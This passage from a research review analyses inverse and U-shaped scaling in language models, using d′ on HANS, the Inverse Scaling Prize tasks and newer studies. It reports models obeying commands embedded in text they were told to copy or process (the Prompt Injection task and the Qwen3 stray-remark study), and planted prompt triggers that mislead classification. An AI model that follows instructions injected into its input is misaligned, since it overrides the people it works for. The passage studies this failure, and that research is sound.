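The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, but there is direct evidence against this for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how much probability three models gave to their correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. The probabilities of correct answers were more spread out in all 42 conditions, by an implied factor of about 1.2 to 1.9.

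An inequality of that size would matter for some of the results above, particularly when the threshold is extreme. Llama 2 13B answered "entailment" on 95.9% of the constituent entailment pairs and on 99.2% of the non-entailment pairs, which gives a d′ of −0.67. With those same rates, the entailment curve would be centered above the other one if its spread were more than 1.39 times as large. For Llama 3 70B the corresponding ratio is 1.23. The 7B model's negative d′ is safer, since changing its sign would take a ratio of 2.46. Cacioli's task is different, so his ratios may not apply to HANS, but they show that the sign of a small d′ isn't certain.

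Laubrock avoids much of this problem by using the whole ranking of the items instead of a single threshold. He calculates the probability that a randomly chosen item of one class has more evidence for that class than a randomly chosen item of the other, and converts this probability to d′. The calculation requires the models' log-odds, not just their labels.

d′ is also unreliable when rates are close to 0% or 100%, because the probit scale stretches differences there. Llama 2 13B's entailment accuracy on the subsequence pairs was 99.7%. At 99.0% its d′ would be 0.77, and at 99.9% it would be 1.54. At exactly 100% the formula gives infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of pairs, and to do the same for false alarms. With the few-shot prompt, Llama 2 70B got 100.0% of the lexical overlap entailment pairs right and 3.6% of the non-entailment pairs.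 With this correction its d′ is about 1.6 for 1,500 pairs of each kind, but the same percentages on 150 pairs of each kind would give only about 1.0. The d′ of a model that gives almost the same answer every time depends partly on the size of the test.

HANS also has two labels, while the models choose among three, so researchers merge neutral and contradiction into non-entailment, using different methods. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) adds the probabilities of the two labels, whereas *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) takes the larger one. If a model assigns 45% to entailment, 30% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, the first method yields "non-entailment" and the second yields "entailment".

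Adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction, instead of taking the larger one, raises the log-odds of non-entailment by up to 0.69. The increase is greatest when the two probabilities are equal. Because the increase varies from pair to pair, the choice of method can change d′ as well as the threshold. The number of labels also affects chance accuracy. A model that picks at random among the three labels gets 67% of the non-entailment pairs right and 33% of the entailment pairs. Its d′ is 0, but its non-entailment accuracy is higher than that of almost any Llama 2 model in the tables above.

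Finally, HANS can't distinguish a label bias from the overlap shortcut, because all its pairs have complete overlap. A model that always answers "entailment" gives the same answers as one that does so only when the words overlap. Telling them apart requires pairs with less overlap, which Rajaee and colleagues used to test BERT after fine-tuning. When between 20% and 40% of the words overlapped, BERT got 95.1% of the non-entailment pairs right but only 64.5% of the entailment pairs. Its *c* was +0.64 on these pairs and −1.93 on pairs with complete overlap. BERT's bias thus depends on the overlap, as expected from the shortcut, while Llama 2 13B leans toward "entailment" on ordinary MNLI pairs too. These results don't show whether mid-sized models adopt the shortcut as an easier task and larger ones drop it.

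A high d′ doesn't guarantee that a model understands the sentences either. In one experiment by McCoy and colleagues, BERT's extra training data included passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did. BERT then got 0% of the entailed passives right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. On a test where most passives were non-entailment pairs, this rule would raise d′ even if the model could not tell who did what to whom.

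## Distractor tasks and U-shaped scaling

Label bias explained most of the dip in Llama 2 Chat's scores at 13 billion parameters. Scores can also fall and then rise with model size if mid-sized models do an easier task with a different answer (a distractor task) instead of the intended one. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize and the PaLM tests that followed it.

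### The Inverse Scaling Prize

For the contest, McKenzie and colleagues asked entrants to submit at least 300 examples of a task and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organizers then tested each entry on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task tuned to the quirks of GPT-3 would not win. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because a dataset with wrong labels would show inverse scaling as better models gave more correct answers that were marked wrong. The people's answers matched 98% to 100% of the labels on every winning task.

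All 11 winners received the smallest prize, $5,000. The organizers did not award the larger prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000, because no entry showed convincingly that the failure it identified would cause serious harm in real use.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by the likely cause of the decline:

| Likely cause | Task | What the model should do | Easier thing to do |
|---|---|---|---|
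| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence with its typo | Fix the typo |
| | Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Finish the quotation as usual |
| | Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | Use its normal meaning |
| | Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Reject it, as people often do |
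| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue the pattern |
| | NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Answer it as if "not" were missing |
| | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places |
| | Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help | Pick the fact that repeats the prompt |
| Spurious few-shot | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome |
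| | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the answer to the last example |

In the strong-prior tasks, larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in pretraining, even though the prompt contradicts it. In the unwanted imitation tasks, larger models more closely reproduce human mistakes in the training text. In the spurious few-shot tasks, the examples in the prompt are correct but also fit a wrong rule.

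These causes are hypotheses, and the boundaries between them are loose. Wei and colleagues, who ran the PaLM tests, suggested a distractor task for each of the 11 winning tasks, while McKenzie and colleagues use the term for only four.

### Three stages on NeQA

NeQA is the clearest example of the distractor account. Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang made it by inserting "not" after "is" in multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset, which reverses the right answer. One of the 300 questions reads "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon".

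McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models pass through stages as they grow:

1. Small models can't handle the question format, so they guess and score about 50%.
2. Mid-sized models know that a beagle is a dog but do not take "not" into account. They choose "dog" and score below 50%.
3. Large models might handle the negation as well, and their scores would rise again.

Most of the contest data covers only the guessing stage and the decline. Models trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored close to chance. Above that level, DeepMind's Gopher, GPT-3 and all the Anthropic models scored below chance. Most model families were still getting worse at their largest size. Anthropic's models of every size also got worse on NeQA as they trained on more text.

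A simple formula shows why more knowledge can lower the score. Suppose that a model knows the relevant fact with probability *k* and guesses otherwise. When it knows the fact, it takes "not" into account with probability *n*. Then

accuracy = ½ + *k* × (*n* − ½).

Accuracy falls as *k* rises if *n* is below one half, and rises with *k* if *n* is above one half. A model that knew 70% of the facts (*k* = 0.7) and always missed the negation (*n* = 0) would score 15%. Accuracy can therefore be U-shaped even though *k* and *n* both rise with every increase in model size.

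The formula also shows why accuracy on NeQA isn't enough to determine what a model is doing. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.0%. A model with *k* = 0.42 that always missed "not" would get the same score, and so would one with *k* = 0.84 that noticed it a quarter of the time. Testing the original questions without "not" would help separate these cases, though Wei and colleagues warn that such a test is imperfect because skill at the distractor task may also help with the true task. It clearly does in NeQA, since a model has to know what a beagle is to answer the negated question.

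### PaLM on the eleven tasks

The largest PaLM model has about twice as many parameters as the largest model in the contest, and Google used about five times as much computation to train it. Wei and colleagues kept the contest's prompts and scoring, which counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where it shows loss (lower is better).

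| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Shape, according to Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
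| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

The recoveries are often partial. The largest model does worse than the smallest on four of the six U-shaped tasks, and better only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On NeQA, the 540B model scores 40%, so it still answers as if "not" were absent more often than it answers correctly, and is only partway to the third stage. With 300 questions, each NeQA score has a standard error of almost 3 points. Sampling noise could explain the difference between the 1B and 540B models, but not the dip at 62B.

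The left side of each U depends on the 1B model, which Google trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the other three. Going from 1B to 8B therefore increases the number of parameters eightfold but the training computation about 150-fold. Without the 1B model, only three tasks would still be U-shaped, and accuracy on Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction would rise at every step. PaLM alone is weak evidence that the decline on these last three tasks is real, but the contest results also suggest that it is, because small models in other families did better on them than somewhat larger ones.

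The correct answer to every question in Modus Tollens is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "No" scores 0%. McKenzie and colleagues think this is why most scores on the task are close to 0% or 100%. The U-shaped curve could come entirely from a label bias that changes with model size, and d′ can't be calculated because the dataset has no questions with the answer "No".

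With only four model sizes, one score can change the shape of the scaling curve. In an early version of the paper, Wei accidentally swapped the 62B scores for NeQA and Hindsight Neglect. The swap would make the NeQA scores in the table 43.7, 46.3, 44.8 and 40.0, which would look like a late decline.

GPT-4's results are some independent evidence of recovery. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy falls across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumps to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 is also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and does well on Into the Unknown, but it does worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors, so its gains may be due to changes other than size.

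Wei and colleagues did not test why any of the curves turn, and they leave the mechanism to later work.

### One example and chain of thought

Wei and colleagues then tried to steer the models away from the distractor by adding one solved example to each prompt. They either drew a different example at random from the same dataset for each question or used the same handwritten example for every question. They also tested the handwritten example with step-by-step reasoning added.

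| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Original | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| | Random example | 51.7 | 56.0 | 34.7 | 52.7 |
| | Fixed example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| | Fixed example with reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Original | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Random example | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| | Fixed example | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
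| | Fixed example with reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |
| Sig Figs | Original | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| | Random example | 41.2 | 37.7 | 34.5 | 74.2 |
| | Fixed example | 40.2 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 72.8 |
| | Fixed example with reasoning | 31.6 | 37.2 | 14.2 | 32.5 |

With one random example, three of the four inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped and the fourth, Redefine, became flat. Wei and colleagues conclude that even one example helps models avoid the distractor. But on Pattern Match Suppression, the recovery disappeared when they used the fixed example, so the effect depends on which example the model sees. In the contest, adding examples made the larger Anthropic models worse on NeQA.

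Having the models write out their reasoning had a bigger effect. It raised the 540B model's accuracy from 61.7% to 89.0% on NeQA and from 47.5% to 83.4% on Into the Unknown, and it removed the dip at 62B on both. These gains would be expected if the models had been choosing the distractor's answer because they skipped a step. On Sig Figs, however, the 540B model's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 32.5%.

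Some of the change in the curves comes from the scoring. For the reasoning prompts, Wei and colleagues let the models write freely and gave credit only if the final answer matched exactly. The 1B model did very badly under these conditions, and its score on Resisting Correction fell from 96.1% with the fixed example to 0.8%. Wei and colleagues think small models can't reason step by step, which is plausible, but low scores from the smallest models can also turn a U or a decline into a rise without any improvement in the large models. They make this point about Redefine, where the curve slopes upward partly because the small models did worse than before.

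### A model with two strengths

A small model shows how a U can arise from two quantities that only ever increase. Let *T* be the strength with which the true task pushes toward the right answer, and *D* the strength with which the distractor pushes toward the wrong one. The average margin is the difference between them:

μ(*x*) = *T*(*x*) − *D*(*x*)

Here *x* counts steps in model size, and each step makes the model eight times larger. Both strengths follow a smooth S-shaped curve, but the distractor rises earlier, because it is easier:

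*D*(*x*) = 3 / (1 + e^(−3(*x* − 1)))

*T*(*x*) = 5 / (1 + e^(−3(*x* − 2.5)))

The constants are invented. The accuracy row is based on the assumption that margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the last row gives the probability of the right answer on a question with an average margin.

| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
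| True-task strength *T* | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 4.09 |
| Distractor strength *D* | 0.14 | 1.50 | 2.86 | 2.99 |
| Average margin μ | −0.14 | −1.45 | −1.95 | 1.10 |
| Accuracy | 44% | 7% | 3% | 86% |
| Probability of the right answer | 47% | 19% | 13% | 75% |

The smallest model performs close to chance because both strengths are near zero. The next two have learned the distractor task but little of the true task. The largest has learned both, and the true task has more influence on its answers.

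The margin falls while the distractor gains strength faster than the true task, and rises once the true task gains faster. The turn therefore comes before *T* overtakes *D*, so a model past the bottom of the U can still answer most questions wrongly. If the true-task strength could reach only 2 instead of 5, the four accuracies would be 44%, 7%, 1% and 9%. This version better fits curves that turn upward but end below their starting point, such as PaLM's on NeQA and Memo Trap.

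Wei and colleagues say that large models learn to ignore the distractor. In the two-strength model, *D* is instead highest in the largest model, but the true task has become stronger. We can't tell from the scores alone which happened, as with word overlap and sentence structure on HANS.

Testing a narrow range of model sizes can also hide the U-shape. A researcher who tested only the two largest models would see accuracy jump from 3% to 86% but miss the decline among smaller models, and might report an emergent ability.

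### Why scoring alone does not produce a U

In the margin model, accuracy is Φ(μ/σ), which always rises with the average margin μ if the spread σ is fixed. A right-or-wrong score can then make steady progress look like a sudden jump, but it can't make it look like a U. When accuracy falls and then recovers, the average margin must have fallen and recovered too.

The same holds for answers of several tokens, since *p*^*K* rises whenever *p* does. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument can explain why the right side of a U looks so steep. In the table above, the last step adds 3 units to the margin and 83 points to accuracy. But the argument can't explain why the left side falls.

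The restriction to a fixed spread matters because, if the spread varies, accuracy can follow a U even while the average margin rises steadily. Suppose the average margins of four models, from smallest to largest, are −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the spread is 8 for the smallest model and 1 for the others. Their accuracies would be 40%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Something like this could happen on multiple-choice tasks if the smallest model strongly favors one option letter. Its margins would be large and positive on the questions where that letter is right and large and negative on the rest, so the spread would be wide. A researcher can check for this by recording both the average and the spread of the margins at each size.

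The Prompt Injection task offers a check on real models because its loss is a continuous measure, with no cutoff between right and wrong. As PaLM grew, its loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 and 2.2, then fell to 1.7. With one random example in the prompt, the losses were 0.1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.4, which Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped. Since performance still declined and partly recovered, this rules out right-or-wrong scoring as the cause on this task, though it doesn't prove that a distractor is responsible.

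### Distractor instructions in Qwen3

More recent studies have looked for inverse scaling in newer models, and their results differ on whether performance recovers. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a decline without a recovery. Models had to carry out a task on a text, such as translating it or extracting the names. Each text contained three stray remarks that looked like instructions, such as a note to output the result as JSON, which the model was supposed to treat as part of the text. GPT-4o graded the responses, and a response passed only if it met five requirements, including following none of the three remarks.

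Su and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. With reasoning mode off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model to 37.6% for the largest. Passing also requires doing the main task correctly, so the small models did not pass just by failing to react to anything. They suggest that the larger models read too much into the text and treat the remarks as requests.

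The pass rate is an all-or-nothing score with five parts, but for the reasons above, this kind of scoring can't turn steady progress into a decline. Su and colleagues also used a continuous measure, perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. They took the 235B model's 131 worst failures and compared the perplexity of these responses with that of correct ones under smaller Qwen3 models.

| Qwen3 model | Perplexity of correct responses | Perplexity of failed responses | Ratio |
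|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

From 1.7B upward, the ratio falls with each increase in model size, so larger models separate the correct responses from the failed ones less clearly. Su and colleagues attribute the decline to this. But the failed responses came from the largest Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models may assign the failed responses higher probability partly because their own writing is more like the largest model's. The ratio also stays above 1 at every size, so even the 32B model assigns higher probability to the correct responses on average.

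The effect of the reasoning mode hints at a recovery in larger models. The mode lowered the pass rate in the ordinary models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised it in three mixture-of-experts models of 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this design from that of size.

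Training can also reverse some of the damage without changing the model's size. After Su and colleagues trained the 8B model with rewards for ignoring the stray remarks, its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and the text came in a single message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction came in the system prompt. In the two-strength model, *T* and *D* depend on more than size.

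### Vision-language models

Models that take both images and text show many declines, but few of them last. *On the Limits of Scale* tested 19 such models from four families on 29,386 questions, comparing every smaller model with every larger one in its family on each type of question. The smaller model was clearly ahead in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), meaning that the questions only it got right outnumbered those only the larger model got right by at least five.

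Within model families, the smallest model outperformed the largest in 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%). Most of the declines therefore occur in the middle of the size range, and the largest models recover the loss.

These curves still give little support to the distractor account. Many of them rise and fall several times. On questions about the mechanics of materials, the eight InternVL models, from smallest to largest, scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%. These scores are all multiples of 1/29, so there were probably only 29 questions. Only 133 of the 375 cases pass an ordinary significance test, even before correcting for the large number of comparisons. The researchers mention sensitivity to plausible wrong options as one of several possible causes but did not test it.

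Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the smaller models' typical advantage from eight questions to zero, but the smaller model stayed clearly ahead in 96 of the 375 cases. The smaller model lost accuracy in 251 cases. Some of the reduction was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the cases for their large gaps, which tend to shrink in a second test.

### Longer reasoning

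Besides model size, developers can scale up the long chain of reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, and users can make it longer too. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In one task, the model reads "You have an apple and an orange", followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities. It then has to say how many fruits there are, and the correct answer is always 2.

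Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. When the prompt contained five irrelevant statements and DeepSeek R1 chose the length of its own reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier. When a model chooses the length, longer reasoning may be partly a result of confusion, since a model that has lost track of the question is likely to write more. But Claude Opus 4 also got worse when Gema and colleagues set the length themselves.

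Performance can also decline on a continuous metric. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits and measured the average size of the error. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's errors grew as it reasoned for longer. Its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, and more on sleep and stress. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this, much as one example helped PaLM.

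Performance recovered in only one of these setups. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose with moderate reasoning, then fell, then rose again at the longest lengths. When the model chose its own reasoning length, accuracy only fell as the reasoning got longer.

Gema and colleagues also reran nine of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. In most cases, accuracy stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning. On NeQA it barely changed for any of the three models, and on Modus Tollens all three stayed above 98%. They conclude that the failures that come with longer reasoning differ from those that come with larger models, so a recovery with one is poor evidence for a recovery with the other.

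## Whether the overlap shortcut acts as a distractor task

If the distractor account applies to HANS, the distractor task is matching words, and the intended task is reading the syntax to see who did what to whom. McKenzie and colleagues say a distractor can be either an easier task that resembles the intended one or a step that the intended task requires. Word matching partly fits both descriptions. In a HANS pair about a doctor and an actor, a model has to find both people in each sentence before it can check which of them paid. On most MNLI pairs with complete overlap, a model could stop after matching the words and still be right.

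Models sometimes write out the mistake that this account predicts. Yuan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended the bankers. Reasoning step by step, the model wrote that the two sentences were "syntactically identical" and answered "entailment". Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this response is consistent with word matching.

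Unlike most of the prize tasks, HANS also includes examples on which the distractor task and the intended task give the same answer, which make up its entailment half. NeQA contains only questions on which the distractor gives the wrong answer, so it corresponds to the non-entailment half of HANS. With both halves, researchers can calculate d′ and check whether a recovery is more than a change in label bias.

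### The missing left side

In the three-stage account, the smallest models score near chance because they can do neither task. But fine-tuned models start near 0% on the HANS non-entailment pairs, which makes sense if even the weakest of them has already learned the distractor. The two-strength model can represent this by keeping the distractor's strength *D* at 3 for every model size and leaving the growth of the true task unchanged.

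| Accuracy | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor grows with size | 44% | 7% | 3% | 86% |
| Distractor at full strength from the start | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 86% |

The bottom row has the shape of the HANS curve, but this only weakly supports the distractor account, because any margin that starts far below zero and rises steadily would give a similar curve. The initial fall from chance would be better evidence, because right-or-wrong scoring can't produce it.

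Even very small models don't show the left side of the U. After one pass through MNLI, Bandel and colleagues' BERT tiny answered "entailment" to nearly every lexical overlap pair. So did the Decomposable Attention model, although it ignores word order and so can't do the intended task. Evidently a very weak model can learn to match words. A model on the left side of the U would have to be too weak to learn even that, and would probably score not far above 33% on MNLI, whereas the weakest model in the fine-tuning studies scored 64%.

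The fall seems to happen early in training. Rajaee and colleagues' pretrained models favoured neither label at the start, and Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa base was near the floor after one epoch but mostly right after six. Together, these results suggest a full U-shaped curve over training time. The starting point is weak evidence about syntax, though, because a model hasn't learned what the labels mean before fine-tuning, much as the smallest models in the contest couldn't handle the question format.

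Accuracy dropped in a similar way during the pretraining of Anthropic's models. McKenzie and colleagues tested 15 saved copies of each model, from 33.6 million to 400 billion tokens of training. On Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy dropped sharply at around 1 billion tokens in every model except the smallest, where it dropped later. The drop can therefore take up a small part of training and end long before anyone tests the finished model.

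### Where the shortcut comes from

Models tested on HANS learn the overlap rule from MNLI. But the contest organizers did not train models on the prize tasks, so the distractor came from either pretraining or the prompt. The closest match to HANS is Hindsight Neglect, whose ten solved bets fit both the intended rule and an easier one. Most high-overlap pairs in MNLI also fit two rules, but MNLI is far larger and includes a few pairs that contradict the overlap rule.

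The number of examples probably explains why only one of the two curves starts at chance. Small models answered Hindsight Neglect almost at random, apparently because they couldn't learn the wrong rule from ten examples. Every model tested on HANS had learned the overlap shortcut from hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs.

McKenzie and colleagues think U-shaped scaling is a natural outcome for tasks with a distractor or misleading examples, since a strong enough model can work out the intended task. They find the outcome harder to predict when the wrong answer comes from a strong prior. HANS belongs to the first group, where accuracy is more likely to recover, and the counterexamples in MNLI give strong models further evidence against the overlap shortcut.

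Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts, so an easy shortcut can be compared with a harder one. They asked models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with four solved examples in each prompt. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label and to test reviews with the other label, so that a model that followed the trigger would answer wrongly. The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary reviews and on reviews with the trigger, calculated from the drops in accuracy they report. SST2 and MR contain movie reviews, and CR contains product reviews.

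| Model | SST2, ordinary / word trigger | MR, ordinary / word trigger | CR, ordinary / sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 / 50.0 | 50.8 / 49.9 | 52.4 / 9.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 / 12.2 | 63.5 / 22.0 | 60.0 / 10.4 |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1 / 84.3 | 83.2 / 67.0 | 90.1 / 40.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1 / 85.3 | 80.5 / 66.8 | 89.3 / 30.7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5 / 85.0 | 87.5 / 75.0 | 89.0 / 39.8 |
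| OPT 13B | 96.0 / 75.4 | 91.6 / 76.0 | 92.3 / 57.7 |

With the word trigger, accuracy follows a complete U, starting at chance, falling far below it and then recovering. With the sentence trigger on CR, the smallest model, GPT-2 base, is already at 10%, and accuracy later rises, as it does on HANS. GPT-2 base was no better than chance at the task in either case, but it could already follow the sentence trigger. This fits the idea that the initial fall of the U is missing when the shortcut is easy enough for the weakest model.

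The evidence has a gap because the recovery falls exactly where the table switches from OpenAI's GPT-2 models to Meta's OPT models. Tang and colleagues themselves conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. They measure the drop from ordinary accuracy, which is larger for the 13B model than for the 1.3B model in six of their eight comparisons. But the 13B model has higher ordinary accuracy, so its accuracy can fall further. In three of the eight comparisons, it is still more accurate than the 1.3B model on the reviews with the trigger.

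Models can pick up a planted rule from very few examples. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one of them hurt accuracy more than a trigger in four. Adding the trigger to the prompt changed accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than 5 points in 35 of 36 comparisons, and the exception was a gain of 6.4 points, so the trigger itself wasn't what confused the models.

Examples in a prompt can also create a bias that only looks like the overlap shortcut. When Yuan and colleagues added three MNLI examples to the prompt, ChatGLM3, a 6-billion-parameter chat model, got 100% of the HANS entailment pairs right and 0% of the others, exactly as a model following the shortcut would. But with the same examples it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, close to chance, so it was probably answering "entailment" to nearly everything.

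Because the overlap rule comes from the fine-tuning data, researchers can weaken it without changing the model's size or pretraining. In *UNMASK*, the best debiasing method raised BERT's HANS non-entailment accuracy from 9.5% to 55.5% on lexical overlap, from 1.4% to 19.3% on subsequence and from 5.3% to 34.7% on constituent pairs. In the two-strength model, the method lowers *D*. Accuracy on subsequence and constituent pairs stays well below 50%, so either some of the distractor remains or BERT is weak at the true task on those pairs.

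### Model size and other differences

In the contest, every model in a family received the same prompt, and the models differed mainly in training computation. McKenzie and colleagues plotted computation on the horizontal axis because it predicts performance better than parameter count does. They warn that comparisons between families can still mislead, since families combine size and data in different proportions. The 2019 HANS curve joins four different architectures, each fine-tuned separately on the task. The same shape appears within the BERT family, but that family shows no decline to compare with a prize task.

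Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, used prompting instead of fine-tuning to test ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. Each prompt contained eight solved MNLI pairs and asked whether it was "definitely true" that the hypothesis held. The table gives accuracy in percent, and d′ is calculated from the totals for each label. A dash marks models whose sizes OpenAI has not published.

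| Model | Parameters | Entailment | Non-ent., lexical overlap | Non-ent., subsequence | Non-ent., constituent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 175B | 56 | 86 | 76 | 85 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | – | 92 | 99 | 70 | 74 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | – | 72 | 98 | 86 | 88 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | – | 97 | 99 | 50 | 61 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 82 | 82 | 27 | 9 | 0.6 |
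| GPT-4 | – | 97 | 94 | 48 | 49 | 2.2 |
| PaLM | 540B | 98 | 97 | 57 | 27 | 2.3 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540B | 100 | 78 | 36 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 94 | 99 | 78 | 27 | 2.0 |
| CodeLlama | 34B | 89 | 96 | 56 | 55 | 1.7 |

Most of these models handle lexical overlap well, but several do badly on constituent pairs. If each heuristic has its own U-shaped curve, the models are at different points on each. Size explains little of the variation. Mueller and colleagues estimate that text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are the same size, yet their d′ ranges from 1.1 to 2.4. d′ differs by only 0.3 between Llama 2 and PaLM, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

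They conclude that a model's pretraining text and further training matter more than its size, and they argue that pretraining on computer code helps. The evidence comes mainly from a different test, in which models transformed sentences. In one version, a model turned a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The eight examples in the prompt fit both "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences, such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the main auxiliary comes second.

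This is a cleaner test of a distractor than HANS, because nothing in the prompt contradicts the wrong rule. A model that chose the main auxiliary must have acquired that preference in earlier training. CodeLlama, whose training data was about 20% code, did significantly better on the questions than Llama 2, whose data was about 4% code, even though CodeLlama has half as many parameters. Code-davinci-002 did best among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

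Code may not be the cause, however. Mueller and colleagues compared a CodeLlama model that was also trained to follow instructions with a Llama 2 model that was not. On HANS itself, they found no consistent advantage for code, and CodeLlama's d′ was lower than Llama 2's.

Most of the mistakes on the questions came from a third rule that Mueller and colleagues hadn't planned for. Models tended to move whichever auxiliary had no "not" attached, even though half of the verbs in the examples were negative. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining, where questions begin with "have" more often than with "haven't". If so, a distractor can come from pretraining even when the prompt gives evidence against it.

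Further training can make a distractor stronger. After PaLM was fine-tuned on instructions to produce Flan-PaLM, its non-entailment accuracy fell from 97% to 78% on lexical overlap and from 27% to 3% on constituent pairs. d′ hardly changed, so most of the fall came from a stronger bias toward "entailment". McKenzie and colleagues found something similar on Resisting Correction, where performance declined more steeply with size in two model series that had received extra training to be more helpful.

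Mueller and colleagues also compared their standard prompt with one whose examples described the grammar of each sentence before giving the answer. They conclude that this reasoning can make models rely more on the heuristics.

| Model | Entailment / non-entailment, standard | Entailment / non-entailment, with reasoning | d′, standard / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 / 82 | 99 / 2 | 1.1 / 0.3 |
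| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 / 81 | 97 / 59 | 2.3 / 2.1 |
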